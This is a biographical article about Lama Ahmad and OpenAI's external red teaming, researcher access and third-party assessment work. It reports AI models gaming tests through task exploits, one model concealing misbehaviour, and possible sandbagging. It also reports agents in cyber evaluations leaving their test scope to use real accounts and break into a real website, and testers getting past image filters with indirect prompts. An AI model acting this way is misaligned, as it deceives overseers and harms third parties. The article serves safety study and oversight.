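# Lama Ahmad: career and work on red teaming and outside research access at OpenAI

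## Education, early work and posts at OpenAI

Lama Ahmad is a researcher at OpenAI. She studied social science, then worked at a United Nations data lab and at Facebook. At OpenAI, she came to lead outside testing of the company's AI systems before release. Her responsibilities have also included support for academics who study OpenAI's models, outside checks on the company's safety claims, and projects that ask the public how AI systems should behave.

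Red teaming is structured testing of an AI system to find harmful outputs, flaws and ways around its safeguards, which are measures that reduce harm from a model, such as trained refusals, filters or monitoring. Ahmad explained in a talk for the OpenAI Forum, a community that the company runs, that the practice came to AI from cybersecurity. OpenAI published the video, *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), with a summary. She included ordinary use as well as deliberate attacks, since a false answer to an honest question is also a fault that testing should find.

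In external red teaming, the testers come from outside the company that built the system. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) includes individual experts, academic groups and specialist red teaming organisations among these testers. In a third party assessment, an outside organisation checks a developer's claims about a model's capabilities or safeguards. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its risks, tests and safeguards, and OpenAI has used its system cards to disclose what outside testers did.

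The line between external red teaming and third party assessment has moved. In their 2024 paper, Ahmad and colleagues cite scientists who tried out OpenAI's o1 models on plans for biology experiments as an example of external red teaming. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) classes a similar exercise, in which experts tested GPT-5 on biological scenarios they had devised, as a third party assessment. It distinguishes such work from red teaming, which it describes as stress-testing specific safeguards.

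### NYU Abu Dhabi

Ahmad was in the class of 2019 at NYU Abu Dhabi, New York University's campus in the United Arab Emirates. She majored in Social Research and Public Policy and minored in Interactive Media, according to the February 2019 NYU Abu Dhabi press release *NYUAD's First Luce Scholar*.

In a March 2024 NYU Abu Dhabi interview, *The Real Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Ahmad said that Politics of Code, a class she took in her second year, "changed my trajectory". The course got her thinking about biases in AI models and the political impact of social media, and she said its readings dealt with the issues she now works on day to day. She also took courses in social science research, data analysis and computer science.

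For her capstone, the year-long project that students at NYU Abu Dhabi complete before they graduate, Ahmad studied tweets from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread propaganda on Twitter around the 2016 US presidential election. She compared the tweets by their links, hashtags, length, sentiment and language to learn which features drove Americans to engage with them, as measured by retweets and likes. Her abstract appears in the university's *Capstone Projects* (2019).

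Ahmad found that some tweet features were associated with slightly different levels of engagement, but the differences were too small to matter, and engagement with the tweets in her dataset was low overall. She concluded that more evidence was needed to understand tweet features as drivers of engagement. She also sorted the tweets by subject using structural topic modelling, a statistical method that infers topics from words that tend to occur together. She then used a regression to predict whether a topic was more likely to appear in tweets the agency had written or in ones it had retweeted. The abstract does not report results for this part of the study.

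She measured retweets and likes, so the low numbers don't rule out that a tweet swayed people who read it without visibly reacting.

Much of her work outside class concerned women in technology. She was president of a student group, Women Empowered in STEM, and set up an annual conference in Abu Dhabi for high school girls interested in science and engineering. She taught creative coding at a university science festival and helped with design workshops for the Girls Education Network. She was student chair of the university's International Hackathon for Social Good for two years, and she chaired the student government's diversity committee.

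By then, Ahmad had also spent two summers as an intern at software startups, one in New Orleans and one in Detroit, according to the profile attached to a 2019 interview, Edarabia's *NYUAD's first Luce Scholar discusses the importance of women in STEM*. In the interview, she said the technical teams she had worked with in the United States were mostly men. She also had a congressional advocacy internship at the Poligon Education Fund that involved political engagement education. She helped start Equal To, a company that aimed to bring data and technology to nonprofits and women-owned startups. The university described her as a founding team member in its press release, while The Asia Foundation described her as a cofounder in a profile.

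According to the press release, Ahmad wanted to "bridge the gap between policymakers and technologists" after graduating. That is a fair description of the jobs that followed.

### Jakarta and Facebook

Ahmad was the first student from NYU Abu Dhabi to win a Luce Scholarship. The Henry Luce Foundation set up the programme in 1974 to give future American leaders a better understanding of Asia. It provides a stipend, language training and a professional placement in Asia to 15 to 18 people a year, and seeks candidates with little experience of the region. Ahmad had two rounds of interviews, one over Skype and one in New York, where former scholars questioned the candidates back to back for a day.

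When the university announced the award, she hoped to work on technology education for women in Malaysia. By the time of her interview with Edarabia, later in her final semester, she was instead preparing to join the Social Systems team at Pulse Lab Jakarta, a joint initiative of the United Nations and the Indonesian government that combines data science with social research. She mentioned two of its projects, one on safe transport for women travelling at night and one on combining large data sources to monitor and respond to natural disasters. She was drawn to the lab because its social researchers and data scientists worked closely together, whereas most organisations, she said, have technology teams cut off from the social setting their products end up in.

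Those expectations were voiced before she arrived, and there is less evidence of what she did there in 2019 and 2020. According to a biography from The Asia Foundation, she worked on the ethical questions that data-driven technologies raise in Indonesia and its neighbours. She took "a human-centered design approach", which starts from the people who will use a technology or live with its effects. The same wording appears in *Lama Ahmad*, a biography from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Neither biography includes a project or publication from that year.

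Ahmad then worked on Facebook's Open Research and Transparency team. Both biographies describe the team's work as concerning the societal impact of Facebook and Instagram, and The Asia Foundation adds that it focused especially on elections and democracy. Neither biography gives her job title, duties or dates. She must have held the post between the end of her Luce year in 2020 and her first appearance at OpenAI in 2022, so for about two years at most.

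Facebook's earlier dealings with academics give some idea of the field she was entering. Researchers need a social media company's data to measure its effects on politics, but the company cannot simply hand over records of what its users did. *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy* (Schrage and Nayak, 2019) described one way around this. More than 60 researchers from 30 institutions in 11 countries were to receive privacy-protected Facebook data. The company left the choice of researchers to a competitive peer review run by the Social Science Research Council, an outside body. Ahmad was still a student when Facebook announced the grants, and her biographies do not connect her with them. But at OpenAI she would again meet the practical problem of how to let independent people study a company's product when the company controls access.

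### OpenAI

No biography of Ahmad gives the date she joined OpenAI, but she was there by 2022, possibly earlier. The earliest evidence of her work there comes from that year's launch of DALL-E 2, a system that makes images from written descriptions. She co-authored the document that set out the system's risks, and the product's web page, *DALL·E 2*, credits her under "Comms, Policy, Legal, Ops, Safety, and Security".

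OpenAI had carried out preliminary risk assessments for two earlier systems, GPT-3 and Codex, but Ahmad and colleagues date its external red teaming of frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, from the DALL-E 2 launch. Ahmad was therefore present at the start of the practice she later led, though the credits do not show who ran that first round.

Descriptions of her job grew more specific over the next two years. Undated biographies from The Asia Foundation and the Knight Institute list her on the Policy Research team, "leading partnerships and research" on the risks and social impact of AI. The speaker biography that OpenAI posted with her Forum talk on 8 March 2024 also lists her on that team, but gives more detail about her work. She led the company's "external assessments of the impacts of AI systems on society", which included the Researcher Access Program (OpenAI's scheme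 for supporting outside researchers who study its models), red teaming, third party assessment and auditing, and public input projects.

Ahmad gave the best account of her job in an interview with NYU Abu Dhabi the same month. She said she designed research questions and worked out what data would answer them and how to get those data. She also managed large programmes, which she said meant finding the right people for a given problem, whether policymakers or academic researchers. She spent a good deal of her time writing blog posts and other material to make the research accessible. She described external red teaming, one of the efforts she was leading, as a way of "involving different groups" in judging a system's risks before release. Her role, as she described it, was closer to designing and directing studies than to sitting at a keyboard trying to trick a chatbot.

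In an interview with her old university, she was asked about AI's biggest opportunities and threats. She compared AI with the internet and expected it to do even more to make information accessible. She was most excited about education and about what AI could do for equity and access. She worried about job automation. "We're seeing glimmers of how that could happen," she said, adding that some of OpenAI's research aimed to understand AI's economic impact and what policies would support people's jobs. She raised this worry without being prompted by a particular incident, although OpenAI had an interest in selling automation. The setting was friendly, and nobody pressed her on how a company should study the harm its own products might do to employment.

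Alongside her job, she became a trustee of The Asia Foundation, a nonprofit that works on development in Asia and had earlier published her Luce Scholar profile. Its undated biography of her as a trustee was online by May 2024, so she had taken the position by then.

The white paper on external red teaming followed on 21 November 2024. Ahmad is the first of its four authors, before Sandhini Agarwal, Michael Lampe and Pamela Mishkin, and the paper is stronger evidence of her own contribution than any biography. The statement that she led all of OpenAI's external assessment work rests on a speaker's note that OpenAI published. Such notes are usually accurate about people's jobs, but they do not show who had an idea or made a decision. OpenAI's November 2025 account of third party assessments lists only the company as author. Ahmad was responsible for this subject according to the March 2024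 biography, but nothing in the post connects her to its wording or to the policies it describes.

By 2025 Ahmad was on a team with a different name. *Speakers & Panelists*, the speaker list for SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language modelling, places her on the "Trustworthy AI Team at OpenAI". It is unclear from the list whether she had changed teams or OpenAI had reorganised them. Her talk was on third party assessments, which had been part of her remit in 2024. The latest record of her position is an aggregator's copy of her X profile from August 2026, which still listed OpenAI.

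## Running an external red teaming campaign

Ahmad wrote *DALL-E 2 Preview: Risks and Limitations* (2022) with Pamela Mishkin and three other colleagues, to accompany DALL-E 2's preview release.

By contrast, OpenAI had let vetted businesses use GPT-3, an earlier language model, commercially while scholars were still probing it for bias, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Sandhini Agarwal, who later co-wrote the white paper on external red teaming with Ahmad, told the journalist that commercial use and research had so far happened in parallel and that "maybe that should change for future models". The journalist thought the DALL-E 2 preview was a step forward, but noted an admission in the risk document that even a harmless preview could prompt others to invest more in the same technology, a risk that testers could not have found by typing prompts into DALL-E 2.

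The white paper describes how OpenAI ran red teaming campaigns as of November 2024. A campaign is one scoped effort to test a particular model, system or risk area. Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for bringing in outsiders. Outsiders can find risks that nobody at the company anticipated. They can also stress-test safeguards. For example, testers of the DALL-E systems used indirect descriptions to get sexual images past the filters, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Outsiders bring knowledge the company may lack, such as knowledge of law, medicine or a region's politics. Finally, their independence makes the results easier to trust because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest.

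These aims compete. Testers looking for unknown risks do best with few instructions and an early model without safeguards, but they can stress-test safeguards only after engineers have built them. Much of the white paper is therefore about how to choose a campaign's design, and it says the best design depends on the model.

Ahmad had discussed some of this in her OpenAI Forum talk eight months earlier. The notice for the talk, OpenAI Forum's *Virtual Event*, describes a shift from internal testing towards a group of outside experts who help the company map the risks in their own fields. In the talk she called red teaming a "full stack policy challenge". According to OpenAI's summary, she meant that it starts when a model is still an idea, continues throughout development and needs several teams to work together.

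### Choosing what to test and who tests it

A campaign begins with threat modelling, a structured way of listing and ranking what could go wrong. OpenAI's staff consider where they expect the new model to be more capable, which kinds of content caused problems before and how people are likely to use the product. Ideally, they attach a question to each area that specifies what the risk is, who faces it and who poses it. For cybersecurity, one question is whether the model makes attacks meaningfully faster or cheaper, or reduces the expertise they require. For bias, one is whether the model would treat people differently if an employer used it in hiring or a bank used it in lending.

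Staff make the first selection of areas to test because they know the model and have seen the early test results. Outside testers can then narrow or widen it. The areas vary considerably between systems. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and how the system depicted different groups of people. Some areas need no human testers if a good enough benchmark already exists.

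The areas then determine whom to recruit. Ahmad and colleagues recommend variety in profession, education, age, gender, location and language. OpenAI fell short of this in the GPT-4 campaign. For the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the roughly 50 outside testers and found that they were largely based in the United States and Europe. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester. Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi and found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi, which a team that spoke only English would have missed.

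Companies can also open the testing to anyone and offer prizes. OpenAI later did so for models that the public can download and modify. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* criticised the challenge because it was unclear which known risks OpenAI had already dealt with. This matters more for such models than for ChatGPT, since OpenAI cannot withdraw them or add safeguards once people have copies.

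### Choosing a version of the model

Testers may get access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development, or to the finished product. Ahmad and colleagues compare four levels of access. Trained refusals are part of the model itself, while filters are part of the system around it.

| What testers see | What the company gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A model before release, without safeguards | An early view of new capabilities, in time to shape the first rounds of post-training (the later training that makes a raw model useful and safer) | The model is harder to use and may not show all it can do. Its safety differs from the product's, and providing it can take extra engineering |
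| A model before release, with some safeguards | A test of refusals and of abilities that post-training adds, in time to shape the system's filters | Its safety still differs from the product's |
| A model before release, with safeguards on both model and system | A test of the filters as well as the model | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement that begin once the product has users |
| The released product | A test of every safeguard in use, and of connected tools | Findings arrive after the public has access |

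Nathan Labenz, a software founder, tested an early version of GPT-4 without all the final safeguards. When he role-played as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating named leaders in the field. In Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, he compared this to testing a car without seat belts and said such cars don't go on the road. His result is evidence of what the underlying model could do, but poor evidence of what a ChatGPT user would have encountered.

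One way around the problem is to test several versions in turn. A GPT-4o tester told Sherwood News that they received five or six versions over three months, with specific functions to test in each. This lets the company check whether its fixes work, but it also makes some findings out of date almost as soon as testers write them down.

### Instructions, interfaces and records

Testers need to know what the model can do, which safeguards it has, which risks matter most and how to report what they find. For exploratory work, OpenAI often gives open-ended instructions. In its email to Labenz, it encouraged him not to limit himself to existing uses. In more structured campaigns, the instructions specify the areas to test, the kinds of attacker to imagine and the form of the report.

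*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red teaming exercises by companies and at a hacker conference, and found drawbacks to both detailed and loose instructions. Detailed instructions steer testers towards problems the company already suspects. Loose ones can produce findings with little bearing on real use, and testers who are short of time tend to return to whichever kind of harm is easiest to produce, so risks that are hard to find may get no attention.

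The interface also shapes the results. API access lets testers use software to send many prompts automatically, while the ordinary product shows them what a user would see. A specialised feedback platform can display several answers side by side and ask set questions about them. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a campaign in which OpenAI asked members of its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts, to talk to o1 and the older GPT-4o side by side and rate the conversations. The interface hid which model was which so that testers could not rate the newer one higher or lower because of its reputation.

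Testers usually record each prompt with the model's answer, the type of risk, a severity rating and their reasons for the rating. The last step of the campaign depends on these records.

### Turning findings into tests

After a campaign, OpenAI's staff review each example to decide whether an existing policy covers it and, if so, whether the model broke that policy. If no policy applies, they must decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Testers and the company can disagree about what is acceptable, and at this stage the company decides.

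The staff can then turn the best material into automated evaluations, repeatable tests in which software, often another model, grades a model's answers. These are easy to rerun whenever the model changes. Ahmad and colleagues take DALL-E 3 as an example. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, a ChatGPT user asked for a picture in ordinary language, and GPT-4 wrote the prompt for the image model. GPT-4 could therefore stop or rewrite a harmful request before DALL-E 3 drew anything.

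Open-ended testing revealed gaps in three areas: images that could spread misinformation, sexual images and images of self-harm. OpenAI chose some narrower topics within these areas and used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts from the testers' own. It ran the enlarged set through the system, and a classifier built on GPT-4 checked each case. The system passed if the language model refused the request or rewrote it enough to comply with policy. OpenAI could repeat this test without the testers. It also used prompts from an early trial of DALL-E 3, which were closer to real use, and relied on synthetic ones where natural examples were hard to find.

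The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* reported that the combined safeguards cut images of public figures to zero in a test with 500 synthetic prompts. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, the true failure rate could still be up to about 0.6%, and that limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Another weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the image prompts, helped to write the test and supplied the grader, so every stage could have missed a kind of harm that GPT-4 failed to recognise. That is a good reason to keep bringing in people who can recognise harms the model misses.

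Testers of GPT-4o's voice feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, unprompted, instead of speaking in its preset voice. This raised concerns about fraud and impersonation, and it was also a product fault because users expect the assistant to keep its own voice. OpenAI used the recordings to build safeguards and an evaluation that detects when the model departs from its preset voice. It also reused the testers' varied voices and accents to check whether the model performed and refused consistently for different speakers.

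Once a company has such a test, it can measure a safeguard's drawbacks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a new image generator built into GPT-4o, whose safeguards OpenAI tested on prompts from external red teaming. With filters alone, 4.5% of results broke OpenAI's policies. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the figure fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals of requests within policy rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how serious the remaining violations are, which these rates don't measure.

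Ahmad had faced this problem after her Forum talk, when people asked about life sciences and healthcare, where an overcautious model is of little use. She replied that red teaming is a measurement tool for tracking risks over time and does not supply definitive solutions. Someone still has to choose how to respond to a finding, such as by changing the model, blocking a list of keywords or writing a new policy.

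### Limitations and criticism

Ahmad and colleagues list six limitations of their method. Findings go out of date because companies keep changing models after release. Campaigns take a lot of time and money, which smaller organisations may not have. Testers must think like attackers and read harmful material, which can damage their mental health. Ahmad and colleagues recommend psychological support, fair pay and informed consent, and Ahmad also co-wrote a workshop paper on red teamers' working conditions. A newly discovered way round a safeguard can help criminals if it leaks. Testers often have research or business interests of their own, and early access gives them a head start on rivals. Finally, as models improve, it takes more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous and more effort to provoke a dangerous one.

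*Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, lists only three of these limitations: ageing findings, leaks and the growing need for expertise. It omits the cost, the harm to testers and the head start, which the paper covers.

The white paper gives no cost figures. Murgia reported that GPT-4's testers each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and that most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If all 50 testers had worked on those terms, they would have spent 500 to 2,000 hours testing, for $50,000 to $200,000 in total. This rough estimate suggests that fees were not the main expense. Staff time may have been scarcer than money. One GPT-4 tester described the OpenAI team to Sherwood News as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work".

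Outside testers who depend on OpenAI for access, pay and permission to speak are independent only in a limited sense. The company chooses the testers, pays most of them and usually has them sign nondisclosure agreements that cover some details of what they find. It also paid Haize Labs for its work on GPT-4o, although the testing firm's chief executive said he helped found it partly because nobody should take AI companies' safety claims at face value. These ties don't make the findings false. Most of the testers who spoke to Sherwood News thought that OpenAI took safety seriously and acted on their feedback, and several of Murgia's interviewees agreed, though Pakzad still found overt stereotypes in later versions of GPT-4.

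In the best-known criticism, Feffer and colleagues warned that when companies and officials offer red teaming as the answer to every risk, it comes close to "security theater", a show of protection that reassures people without making them much safer. They surveyed 104 research papers as well as the six exercises, one of which was OpenAI's work on GPT-4, and found no agreement on what red teaming was or how to tell whether it had succeeded. Companies had no common standard for disclosing results. They published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases and did not disclose the full cost in any of them.

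All six exercises uncovered problems, and none led a company to withhold its model. This doesn't prove that the red teaming was for show, since the companies may have fixed what the testers found, but they said so little about their fixes that outsiders often could not check. Feffer and colleagues add that an internal team is unlikely to recommend blocking a release, while an external team might recommend it but usually has no power to enforce it. They still did not want companies to give up red teaming, because in every case it had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

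Ahmad and colleagues cite this criticism and agree that red teaming is not a panacea. Their paper answers many of the questions that Feffer and colleagues wanted companies to ask, such as who the testers are, which version they see and what instructions they get. They write much less about how much risk is acceptable and who must act on a bad result. They write that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability", but they do not say who should set the thresholds or what should happen when a model crosses one.

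OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o shows why an outside rule might matter, since a company that sets its own tests can also set the deadline for them. According to the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the evaluations required by OpenAI's safety framework into a single week, despite complaints from employees. These evaluations were not external red teaming, and staff had expected the model to pass.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, think AI red teaming starts too late and covers too little. Military planners developed red teaming to challenge assumptions before a plan went ahead, whereas AI companies mostly attack a model they have already built. Majumdar and colleagues would begin by asking whether a problem needs AI at all, and continue through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the system is retired. They would also study how models,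 users and institutions affect one another, since these interactions can cause harm even when the model passes its own tests.

This is only partly fair to Ahmad. She had said in her talk that red teaming should start at the idea stage, and the white paper covers whole systems as well as bare models. But all four of the paper's access levels require a model to test, and none of its steps gives outsiders a say in whether OpenAI should build a product. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the wider programme needs much more coordination within a company, and that methods from cybersecurity may not carry over to systems that behave unpredictably.

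### Human and automated testing

In her Forum talk, Ahmad said models were becoming more useful for generating test cases, but people remained essential for new and subtle risks. OpenAI released a study of automated red teaming alongside the white paper. Earlier automated methods tended to repeat known attacks or invent new ones that failed, so the researchers trained a model by rewarding attacks that worked and differed from its previous ones.

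Automation has since gone much further. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an internal model that attacks other models. The company used it in training GPT-5.6, and in one comparison it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for human red teamers. People had set the goals of those attacks in advance, so the result does not settle Ahmad's point about noticing risks that nobody has thought to list. OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that outside assessors had begun working inside the company.

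## Giving outside researchers and assessors access to models

According to her 2024 OpenAI biography, Ahmad also led the Researcher Access Program and third party assessment. Outsiders have more freedom in both than in a red teaming campaign, since many bring their own questions and methods. OpenAI published its rules for both without naming individual authors.

### Grants and early access

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits for its API, which lets software send requests to OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must hold a post at a university or other research organisation, or belong to a nonprofit that does research, and must be in a country where the API is available. The company especially wants applications from early-career researchers and from people with little money or institutional support.

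OpenAI reviews applications every three months. It checks that the applicant and institution are genuine, and judges whether the proposal fits the programme's research priorities. Credits expire after a year, and researchers who need more must apply again.

The suggested topics include AI's effects on society, fairness in language models, ways people could misuse the API, how well models handle rephrased or misspelt questions, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The grant suits interpretability poorly because credits pay for a model's answers but don't give access to its internal workings. A thousand dollars can pay for a study that involves sending a model many short questions, but it would not cover much of the long testing of AI agents described below.

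Safety research can also look like abuse, because someone studying misuse may need to send requests that OpenAI forbids. A grant does not exempt researchers from OpenAI's usage policies. Those who think OpenAI has suspended their account by mistake can appeal through its help centre.

The credits work only on models that are already public, so a grantee's findings come too late to affect the release. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* (2024) invited safety and security researchers to apply for early access to its next frontier models. They could build new tests of dangerous capabilities, or controlled demonstrations of how a model might cause serious harm. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. The scheme was narrower in scope than the Researcher Access Program, which would be a much better fit for a sociologist studying chatbots in schools, for example.

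OpenAI chooses the participants in both schemes, whereas Facebook left the choice of researchers for its 2019 data grants to an outside research council. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI and advised it on policy, complained to Fortune in January 2026 that AI companies were working out the norms for outside testing on their own, with "no one forcing them to work with third-party experts". He had just launched AVERI, a nonprofit that is developing standards for independent audits.

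His complaint matters much more for unreleased models, which nobody outside the company can test without its consent, than for the grants, since anyone can study a public model at their own expense. OpenAI says that it wants a diverse group of qualified assessors and that lasting relationships "built on trusted access" help everyone keep up with new risks.

### Three forms of third party assessment

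*Speakers & Panelists* lists Ahmad's SoLaR talk as "Third party assessments and assurances for deploying safer AI systems". In its November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI divided third-party assessments into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and expert probing.

In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation applies its own methods to an early version of a model. For GPT-5, outside groups studied whether the model could carry out long tasks alone, deceive people or evade oversight, plan laboratory work, or mount cyberattacks. Those working on cybersecurity and biology received versions with and without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Several groups could also read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This helps to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly because it recognises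 a test. The reasoning may reveal that the model is hiding an ability, even when its wrong answer is the same one a model without that ability would give.

OpenAI used a methodology review for gpt-oss, models that anyone can download and modify. To find out whether a malicious user could retrain them to reach a high level of biological or cyber capability, OpenAI tried to do so itself. Few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI showed outside assessors its methods and results over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It changed the final experiment in response, published a list of the suggestions it had adopted, and explained why it had rejected the others. This is a sensible way to use scarce expertise, but the reviewers depended on evidence that the company had produced and chosen to share.

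In expert probing, specialists try a model on realistic problems from their own field and fill in surveys about it. A panel tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, on their own biological scenarios. They used a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI trains to answer any request, even a harmful one. They scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The novice scores were the experts' judgements, not measurements of how beginners performed.

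Ahmad and colleagues had counted this kind of expert testing as red teaming a year earlier, so similar work may appear under different names in system cards from different years.

### Contracts, payment and independence

Assessors sign nondisclosure agreements. According to contract excerpts that OpenAI published, assessors may use their work for noncommercial research and publication if they reveal no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing first. A model's outputs are confidential if OpenAI has not released that version by the time the assessor wants to publish. Assessors often test checkpoints that differ from the final product, so some results can stay confidential after launch unless OpenAI agrees otherwise.

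OpenAI gave more detail in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Assessors who rerun their tests on the released model can publish without approval. OpenAI shows assessors any summary of their pre-release work that it plans to publish, but it has "the final say" on what goes into its system cards. The longest continuous access any outside assessor had to its o3 model before release was between two and three weeks.

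OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or API credits, and says payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, takes no payment for its assessments. METR does accept free access to models. Separating payment from results removes the most obvious reason to give a favourable verdict, but both paid and unpaid assessors still need OpenAI to invite them back.

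Supporters of these terms argue that a company will share more with people who have promised to keep its secrets, and that reviewing a report before publication lets it catch leaks and factual mistakes. METR broadly accepts this. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it said the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But it pointed out that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

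The same report shows that an assessor can also depend on the developer for information. METR asked OpenAI, for example, whether training had given the model any reason to hide its reasoning, and whether OpenAI knew of techniques that would greatly improve the model's performance. METR assumed the answers were true and did not verify them independently.

METR also had little time. It received its first version of the model on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected the second version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. METR says elsewhere that this kind of evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

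Still, OpenAI has approved unflattering reports. METR (2026) published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol under similar terms, and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It also described the model concealing misbehaviour, drawing partly on incidents that OpenAI had chosen to share. This is decent evidence that OpenAI doesn't use its approval power to remove all bad news, though it could have blocked other reports without readers knowing.

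### Judging a result

A favourable or alarming result may also be wrong. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that assessors state exactly what claim a test supports and how they checked that the result was valid. Its best example is METR's test of GPT-5.4, which first put the model's "time horizon" at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those successes.

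According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these hours measure how long a human expert needs to complete a task, as a gauge of its difficulty, not how long the model ran. METR mostly pays skilled professionals to do a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records their times. It then has the model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. On the corrected estimate, GPT-5.4 had a 50% chance of completing a task of this kind that would take an expert six hours. The experts knew little about the projects beforehand, so someone already familiar with them might need less time.

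Exploits can change the estimate a great deal, as METR's figures for three OpenAI models show:

| Model | Exploits not counted as successes | Exploits counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | about 3 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | about 6 hours | about 13 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 11 hours | more than 270 hours |

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's software flagged 27 of 385 attempts as suspicious, and human reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. Those 14 were only about 4% of the attempts, but they moved the estimate by more than an hour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of scoring rule changed the estimate more than twentyfold.

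Counting an exploit as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, while counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task without it, which may be untrue. METR also tried leaving out the affected attempts, but this removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, and so gave GPT-5.6 Sol an estimate of 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of its three figures robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

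Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools and keeps track of its work. OpenAI now asks assessors who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding product. A weak harness or a small budget can make a model look less capable than it is. In one cyber evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a tenfold increase in the budget raised performance by up to 59%.

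But the developer's harness isn't always the best. In METR's preliminary comparison, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour in Codex, well below its result in METR's usual harness. OpenAI's request for a baseline is therefore reasonable only if assessors remain free to try other harnesses.

Sandbagging is harder to rule out. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, gave GPT-5.5 reasons to believe that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. Its correct answers are therefore weaker evidence against sandbagging than they would be if it had thought the situation was real.

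### Accidents during cyber evaluations

Outside testing can cause harm. To learn what a model could do for a skilled criminal, cyber evaluators often turn off some of its safeguards and give it targets to attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed two accidents of this kind in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute asked AI agents to break into a simulated network. It gave them live internet access so they could download tools, as a real attacker would. It later identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real accounts and services outside the simulation while it looked for a way in. The others involved another company's models. The institute had told the agents which networks to attack but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet, which it thinks may have contributed.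 It noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour.

The security company Irregular meant to run its test offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. A fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular found no effects beyond that site's data, though its audit was still under way when OpenAI published its account. Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards to the test environment.

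OpenAI promised to review how it identifies risky evaluations, approves internet access or reduced safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. It also wanted clearer procedures for reporting incidents. It did not announce new rules immediately. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems assessors find before the findings are published.

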